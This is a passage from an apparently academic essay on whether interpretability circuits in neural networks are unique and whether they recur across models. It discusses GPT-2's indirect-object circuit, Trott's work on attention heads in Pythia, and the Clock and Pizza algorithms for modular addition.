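Recent work extends the objection to GPT-2 itself. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a set of connections that performs the indirect-object task with everything else set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both produced the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Further searches found 20 good sets with less and less in common. The researchers also found a good set with only three connections, and they could still find other good sets after ruling out any one of the three.

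Chen and colleagues think that many distinct mechanisms, with few connections in common, support the task at once in normal operation, unlike the backup heads, which take over only after damage. In their view, the circuits researchers discover are real and causally relevant, but nobody should call any one of them *the* mechanism.

The experiment is strong evidence that searching for a small, accurate set of connections won't reliably find the same set each time, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many independent mechanisms. When the researchers removed only the first set, the rest of the network chose the right name 46 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing between the two names would. Yet 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the second set were a separate mechanism that does the task in the working network, we would expect it to keep doing the task.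 Perhaps the 96 connections the two sets share matter more than their number suggests, or perhaps the second set works only when the rest of the network is removed.

The criterion was also undemanding. A set of connections passed if it ranked the right name above the wrong one, even if it didn't match the network's margin between the names or reproduce its errors. Setting everything else to zero also puts the network in a state it never enters in normal use, which is why Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation. A search with that much freedom may find connections that can do the task but aren't the ones the network normally uses for it.

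The original circuit is still not secure, because its completeness tests had already shown that something was missing. On the test against rival models, the groups of heads have a lot of independent support from swaps and attention patterns, but the claim that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism has little.

Finding the circuit in other networks would not answer the objection either. If 85 sub-networks fit one XOR network, the same 85 fit an exact copy of it, and a researcher who misread the first network could misread any number of copies in the same way. Only further experiments for which the competing explanations predict different results would help, and researchers can run these on a single network.

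### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers have also proposed ways to choose between explanations that fit the data. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with a real dispute in which two teams gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same trained model. The paper first sets out four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation of a network. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make testable predictions. None of these conditions involves a second network, so a circuit in a single model instance can be a valid explanation.

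They then list *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who says that good explanations are *hard to vary*, meaning that any slight change makes them less accurate or more complicated. If researchers can swap one logic gate for another in their account of an XOR network without making the explanation worse, it is easy to vary, which is a reason to distrust it even before anyone finds a rival.

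Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy and testability but poorly for three virtues connected with generality: unification, appeal to general laws, and *co-explanation*. The last of these measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time:

co-explanation = log [P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)]

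where P(… | E) is the probability of an observation if explanation E is true. Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½ but implies that they occur together or not at all. The probability of both is then ½ instead of ¼, and the score is log 2. An explanation that treated them as unrelated would score zero.

This formula does not require the observations to come from different networks. An account of one model could do well if it used the same parts to explain many of the model's tasks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that induction heads contribute to several. They are right that most circuit researchers study one task at a time and say little about how circuits overlap. But shared parts are not always evidence of a shared explanation. Researchers first identified induction heads as heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, but in the indirect-object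 circuit they supply a position, so someone who assumed that they always do the same job would misunderstand the circuit.

The method they consider most promising is the *compact proof*, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Researchers could get such a guarantee without understanding the network by running it on every possible input. For the indirect-object task, 100 names and 15 templates give 148,500 sentences, even with the places and objects held fixed. A good explanation should allow a much shorter calculation and still give a minimum close to the true accuracy. The guarantee covers only one network and a stated set of inputs, so it can test a narrow explanation without requiring it to apply more widely. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for large models.

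Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think the field should look for general principles instead of only describing cases. They compare listing every feature in a model to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved or interact. The comparison fits a list of features, but it doesn't fit a circuit that researchers have tested by intervention. Unlike a list of names, such a circuit can be used to work out what would happen if they changed something.

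Their case for unification also differs from Kitcher's. They value it as a sign that an explanation is true, so a general explanation would be more likely to be true than a narrow one. This gives researchers a reason to look for wider patterns while they are still unsure of a circuit. But it doesn't imply that a thoroughly tested circuit explains less because it is the only one of its kind.

Wang and colleagues also defend their narrow focus by comparing GPT-2 small to biology's model organisms, such as Morgan's fruit flies. They expect a detailed account of one task in one model to reveal things that occur more widely, such as backup heads and heads that pass on a position instead of a word. This is a prediction about other networks, so further work on GPT-2 small cannot confirm it.

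## Whether the same circuits recur in other networks

To find out whether other language models pick "Mary" the same way GPT-2 small does, researchers must either examine those models or infer the answer from GPT-2 small. The inference requires a reason to think the networks are alike. It can be wrong even if the explanation of GPT-2 small is completely correct, and such an error would not make that explanation any worse.

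### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of image-recognition networks, mainly InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, they claimed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The last claim is the *universality hypothesis*. They called all three claims speculative and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

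Their evidence for universality came from simple visual features. They found neurons that detect curves in four different network designs. All four also had neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, which helps locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal. Two neurons in different networks can respond to mostly the same images but detect different things. For example, a fur detector and a detector of dogs' bodies would both respond to photographs of dogs. Better evidence would show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks, and that similar weights connect them.

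Researchers have since looked for matching neurons in language models. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), early studies found few direct matches, but later work identified neurons with consistent meanings in independently trained GPT-2 models. The later results support universality for some features but are weaker evidence that circuits recur, because two networks could contain the same features and connect them differently.

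Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research would change but not end if the universality hypothesis were false. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every network. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". There could also be intermediate cases in which only some lessons carry over. Whether the hypothesis is true therefore affects which networks are worth explaining.

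### What makes two circuits the same

Psychologists call the study of individual cases *idiographic* and the search for generalizations *nomothetic*. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applies the distinction to circuits. Listing a circuit's heads by position, such as "layer 3, head 1", may be enough for an idiographic study, but it doesn't help with other networks because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 1 in another network's third layer is no more likely to do the same job than head 7 is.

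Anyone who claims that two networks have the same circuit therefore has to say in what respect. Neurophysiologists face a similar problem when they classify cells despite variation like that in Prinz and colleagues' lobster simulations. Trott proposes five ways in which circuits can correspond:

- **function:** components in both networks do the same job;
- **position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth;
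- **development:** they form at a similar point in training;
- **relation:** they interact with other components in similar ways;
- **configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or geometric structures in the networks' weights or activations.

Induction heads do well on the first four. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, where they sit at similar relative depths and form at similar times. They always work with a previous-token head.

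Trott thinks that function is probably the only necessary condition, but that the others are informative too. For example, two circuits might do the same job but form at different times, which is worth knowing, especially if something else about the networks predicts the difference. Two circuits that correspond in several ways also seem more likely to be the same mechanism.

Configuration is the hardest to judge, because networks can represent the same features in different directions. Suppose one network represents "plural" by the pair of numbers (1, 0) and "past tense" by (0, 1), while another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). These pairs look different when compared directly, but rotating the first network's directions by about 53 degrees gives the second's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that networks trained from different random starting points learn the same features in this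 sense, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, a small language model. If this is right, methods that read activations should carry over to another network, after the rotation, better than methods that depend on particular weights. It is not yet known whether this holds for much larger models.

*Universality* is therefore too broad a term for a yes-or-no question. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models trained on computer code, criticizes most earlier work for treating it as one. The study measures how much circuits for different languages overlap. The ranking of the overlaps carried over from one model to another, but the amount of overlap did not.

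### When attention heads form, and where

Trott tested two of the five kinds of correspondence on heads that attend to the previous token (a word or part of a word). He used models from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. He studied 36 networks, nine at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). The nine networks of each size were trained from different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights.

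He gave the networks sentences from ten English stories and scored each head by

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives from token i to the token before it. If a head gives shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in a sentence of four tokens, its score is 0.8. Trott calculated these scores at 16 points in each network's training.

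High-scoring heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve, fitted to each network's highest score at each point in training, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, and their scores rose faster and reached higher peaks.

The position of the heads varied much more. In the smallest models they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but their position was otherwise not very consistent. Trott concludes that the timing of the heads' appearance is systematic but their location is not.

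The agreement on timing is probably less precise than it looks. Only four of the 16 points came after step 1,000, and the gaps before that were wide. A head that formed at step 600 and one that formed at step 900 would both first appear at step 1,000. The scores also mostly start low and rise once, so they will be highly correlated between any two networks where they rise at roughly the same time.

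A more important limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that he didn't test what the heads do for the network. The study is good evidence that a pattern of attention recurs, but not that a mechanism does, because a head could attend to the previous token even if the rest of the network didn't use the information it copied. Ruling this out would require removing the heads or swapping their activations to see whether the predictions change.

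Trott also considers the objection that he chose very simple heads and very similar networks. He replies that he did so deliberately, because if generalization is possible at all, it should be possible here. This is a sensible place to start, though we can't infer much about harder cases from success in the easiest one.

### The indirect-object circuit in other models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did test function. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at points throughout training on 300 billion tokens. Besides the indirect-object task, they used three others:

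- choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier;
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year;
- making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are".

For each model they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

Individual heads often changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which raised the score of the next item in a sequence, lost this function late in training, just as a different head gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same.

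To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, then measured how much each of its main steps contributed at other points in training and in larger models. For example, they compared the effect of disabling the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers with the effect of disabling all input to the name movers. The scores were generally above 50 per cent and stayed stable even while heads were changing roles.

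This is much stronger evidence of recurrence than attention patterns alone, because it comes from interventions. But the measurements were designed around a known algorithm, so they could show that its steps were still important in the larger models, but not what else those models do. With a score of 60 per cent, other routes could also contribute substantially.

The circuits also differ between models. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones do. GPT-2 small has negative heads that lower the score of the right name, but the corresponding heads in Pythia mostly lower the score of the wrong one. Someone who applied the GPT-2 explanation to Pythia would therefore expect removing these heads to help the model, but they contribute to its success.

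Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A diagram of a small model's circuit would therefore probably leave out parts of a larger model's circuit, even if the main steps were the same.

Tigges and colleagues point out that Pythia models share an architecture and a training procedure. The models were also trained on the same data, so agreement among them is weak evidence about networks built or trained differently. Harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

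*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the family. It notes that the heads that raise the score of the next item in a sequence recur in several model families. It also reports that the indirect-object circuit varies with the sentence template in a Pythia model and in Google's Gemma-2 2B, as it does in GPT-2 small.

### Adding on a clock face

Researchers can compare whole algorithms more easily on tasks with a known set of right answers. The most popular such task is *modular addition*, in which numbers return to zero when they reach a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

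In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this with 113 numbers instead of 12. Their explanation, now called the *Clock algorithm*, is easiest to follow on a real clock face:

1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees.
2. Add the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees.
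3. Give each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and this total. The answer 1 is at 30 degrees, so it scores 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score about 0.87.

The right answer scores only 0.13 more than the next-highest answers, so a small error could change the result. The network therefore uses several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If a second circle places successive numbers 150 degrees apart, 0 and 2 score −0.87 on it, which cancels their score on the first circle. The right answer now totals 2, and the next-highest answers, 3 and 11, total 1 each. Researchers call the spacing of each circle its *frequency*.

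To test whether every network trained on such a task does this, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider family of tasks based on mathematical groups. A *group* is a set with a rule, subject to certain conditions, for combining any two members into a third. The hours on a clock form one group. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another, since doing two rearrangements in a row gives the same result as doing some third one.

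Mathematicians can represent the members of a group by grids of numbers called matrices, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. There are usually several basic ways to do this, called *irreducible representations*. For the clock, each frequency corresponds to one of them. For the cards, the simplest useful one assigns 1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks turn both inputs into matrices, multiply them and use the product to score each answer. The Clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

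They trained networks of two designs on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this algorithm, but the representations differed from network to network. They trained 50 networks of the same design on the five-card task from different random seeds. Most commonly, a network learned two representations, typically the odd-or-even one and one that uses four-by-four grids. Other networks learned different representations or more of them.

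Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality. *Strong universality* means that networks trained in similar ways all develop the same features and circuits. *Weak universality* means only that the same principles apply to all of them, while each network implements those principles in a somewhat arbitrary way. They took their results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, and concluded that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks".

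This conclusion is about other networks. In the network they studied most closely, removing the four-row representation's contribution to the output raised the error measure from almost zero to 7.2, well above the roughly 4.8 expected from random guessing. That result helps explain this network even if the next one uses another representation. But predicting the same result for the next network would be a mistake without checking which representations it has.

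### Averaging instead of adding

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a more serious kind of variation. They trained two similar transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the Clock algorithm. The other, which gave every input the same attention, also placed the numbers on circles but computed the sum from them differently.

They called the second method the *Pizza algorithm*. The network finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint is in the direction of 15 degrees. So is the midpoint of 0 and 1. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each of the other answers has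 its own line. The network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, and this divides the circle into slices like a pizza.

The two algorithms score the right answer differently. On a single circle, the Clock score is always 1. The Pizza score depends on how far the midpoint of the two numbers is from the centre. That distance is about 0.97 for 0 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. Pizza fails completely for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

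Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. When they isolated each of the three main circles in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With only one circle left, the network was right 33 per cent of the time and failed on inputs separated by particular distances. With three circles it was right 91 per cent of the time, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

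Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set between ordinary and uniform. The networks mostly used the Clock algorithm when attention was closer to ordinary, and the Pizza algorithm when it was closer to uniform. The change was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary before they switched to the Clock algorithm. The researchers explain this by the arithmetic each algorithm requires. The Clock algorithm multiplies the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the other layers can easily compute. Some networks appeared to combine the two algorithms.

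Many networks may use neither of the two algorithms. By the researchers' strict standard, only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements, which included lines and more complicated curves, for later study.

All these networks learned the same task, and the successful ones gave the same answers. Someone who had studied only the Clock network would have had a good explanation of it but no reason, from its behaviour alone, to suspect that a slightly different network worked in another way. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the worry that, if small networks can learn quite separate circuits for one task, a large language model may contain many of them at once, as Chen and colleagues believe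 GPT-2 does for indirect objects.

### A single abstract algorithm

Dashiell Stander and colleagues re-examined networks trained on rearrangements in 2024 and concluded that they sort the possible answers into subsets called *cosets*, rather than multiplying matrices as Chughtai and colleagues had proposed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, take this result as a refutation of the earlier claim of universality and offer a new one.

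They start from the *Chinese remainder theorem*. On a 12-hour clock, we can find 10 + 3 from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 also leaves 1, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both of these lists, which are called cosets.

This shortcut doesn't work for a prime number such as 59, which can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use *approximate cosets* instead. Suppose there are 11 numbers and a neuron's activity follows a cosine wave with frequency 4. The neuron responds most strongly to 0 (1), then to 3 and 8 (0.84), then to 5 and 6 (0.42), and its values for the rest are negative. The five numbers with positive values form a chain in steps of three: 5, 8, 0, 3, 6. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other chains, and the right answer is the number with the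 most support overall.

On this account, the Clock and Pizza algorithms are two ways of carrying out the same general plan. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, including the designs Zhong and colleagues used, and fitted waves to the activity of individual neurons. Simple waves fitted nearly all the neurons in the first layer, and networks generally stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons with their fitted versions. Deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated combinations of waves.

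Their theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the largest number on the clock, and their measurements fit this well. They can't yet explain one exception. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each input) learn every possible frequency, which means 29 for a clock of 59. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces this to a handful.

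This unification probably corrects some of the earlier claims about how different Clock and Pizza networks are. If their first-layer neurons do nearly the same thing, it is misleading to say the two networks have nothing in common. The general plan also explains why networks of such different designs develop neurons that respond to similar waves, which the separate accounts do not.

But the general plan alone isn't enough to predict what happens when someone removes all but one of a network's circles. In the Pizza network, accuracy drops to zero for pairs of numbers that are certain distances apart, while in the Clock network it doesn't depend on the distance. To predict this, we need to know whether the network adds angles or averages positions, which the plan leaves out. McCracken and colleagues compare the plan to a standard method for searching a network of points. Programmers can write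 that method in different ways that produce very different machine code, so they still have to read the code to find a fault in it.

The unified account therefore adds to the narrow ones. By Kitcher's measure, it reduces two patterns to one but loses conclusions about individual networks. As with normalization, researchers had to analyze particular networks before they could see what the networks shared. If Stander and colleagues are right, the earlier attempt at unification seems to have gone wrong at this stage.

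McCracken and colleagues go further and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Their experiments cover modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' results for rearrangements. The conjecture is attractive because these two kinds of group are at opposite extremes of mathematical complexity, but McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested any of the groups in between.

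### Learning about a large network from a small one

Most people who study toy networks hope to learn about larger ones. The philosopher Catherine Stinson considers a similar inference, from artificial networks to brains. She argues that an unrealistic network can help explain a brain if both are instances of the same *generic mechanism*, a type of mechanism whose members share certain parts and organization but may otherwise differ. Findings about the network then apply to the brain if they follow from the shared features.

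Before carrying a result over from a small network to a large one, researchers need some evidence that both belong to the same type and a reason to think that the result follows from belonging to that type. Gerbils and humans share coincidence detectors but not head size, so only some findings about gerbil cells carry over to humans. Similarly, studying a small Pythia model may reveal that name movers depend on S-inhibition heads in larger models, but it would be wrong to conclude from the small model that larger ones lack duplicate token heads.

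Circuits found in specially trained networks may also fail to recur in ordinary ones. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained *weight-sparse transformers*, in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This made it much easier to isolate small, readable circuits for simple tasks. But the training that made the circuits readable may also have changed how the networks do the tasks. An ordinary transformer, trained without this constraint, might spread the same task over many more components or do it differently.

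Gao and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate activations between the two. Changes in the sparse network can then produce corresponding changes in the ordinary one. They call these results preliminary. The approach is promising because it involves testing the ordinary network itself, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they checked their replacement model by changing activations in Claude.

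Once such tests succeed, though, the evidence for the explanation comes from the large network. The small network suggested what to look for, which may have saved months of work. On its own, even a well-understood small network gives only a hypothesis about a large one.

### Auditing one model and building a science of networks

How much it matters whether a circuit recurs in other networks depends on why someone wants an explanation. An auditor who needs to know why a hospital's model recommends one treatment over another has to explain that model. If the explanation is accurate and covers the relevant inputs, it doesn't matter that a rival company's model works differently.

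Universality could still help the auditor decide which components to examine first, but it could mislead an auditor who assumed that a familiar-looking head had its usual function. The negative heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia show how easily this could happen. Updates to the model after the audit are a harder problem. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that an algorithm can persist through further training while the heads that carry it out change, so an auditor would have to look for the algorithm's steps again instead of rechecking the same heads. Tigges and colleagues didn't study *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

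A scientist who wants to know how networks in general solve a type of problem has to compare many of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a behaviour shared by many networks should depend mainly on what they have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of those networks. The paper suggests that much of this common structure may come from the training data. In that case, the explanation of why a circuit recurs would be partly etiological, since similar data would have led to similar circuits.

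Trott considers the view that circuits research is idiographic, meaning that it aims to explain particular models. He accepts that generalization would then not be a concern, but he doubts that the view describes the field, since leading researchers have said they are looking for universal circuits. He seems right about their ambitions, but a field can pursue both aims, and a study can explain one model without helping to find universal circuits. It becomes a problem when researchers defend a study as an explanation of one model and then discuss its results as facts about language models in general.

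Another objection is that automated methods will soon make generalization unnecessary, because software could find the circuits in any new model within hours. Chughtai and colleagues make the related point that a failure of universality would be a reason to develop methods that work directly on the models people care about. Trott replies that researchers with descriptions of a great many networks would still need a way to explain how and why those networks resemble each other. This is true for a science of networks, but automation would remove most of an auditor's need for universality, provided the software could verify its circuits.

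The last objection Trott considers is practical. Few developers release several versions of a model trained from different seeds, or copies saved during training, so most claims about universality are hard to test. He adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. He thinks these are reasons to release more suites like Pythia rather than give up on the question. Until then, a researcher who finds a circuit in three well-known models can report that it occurs in those three, but can't reliably estimate how common it is.
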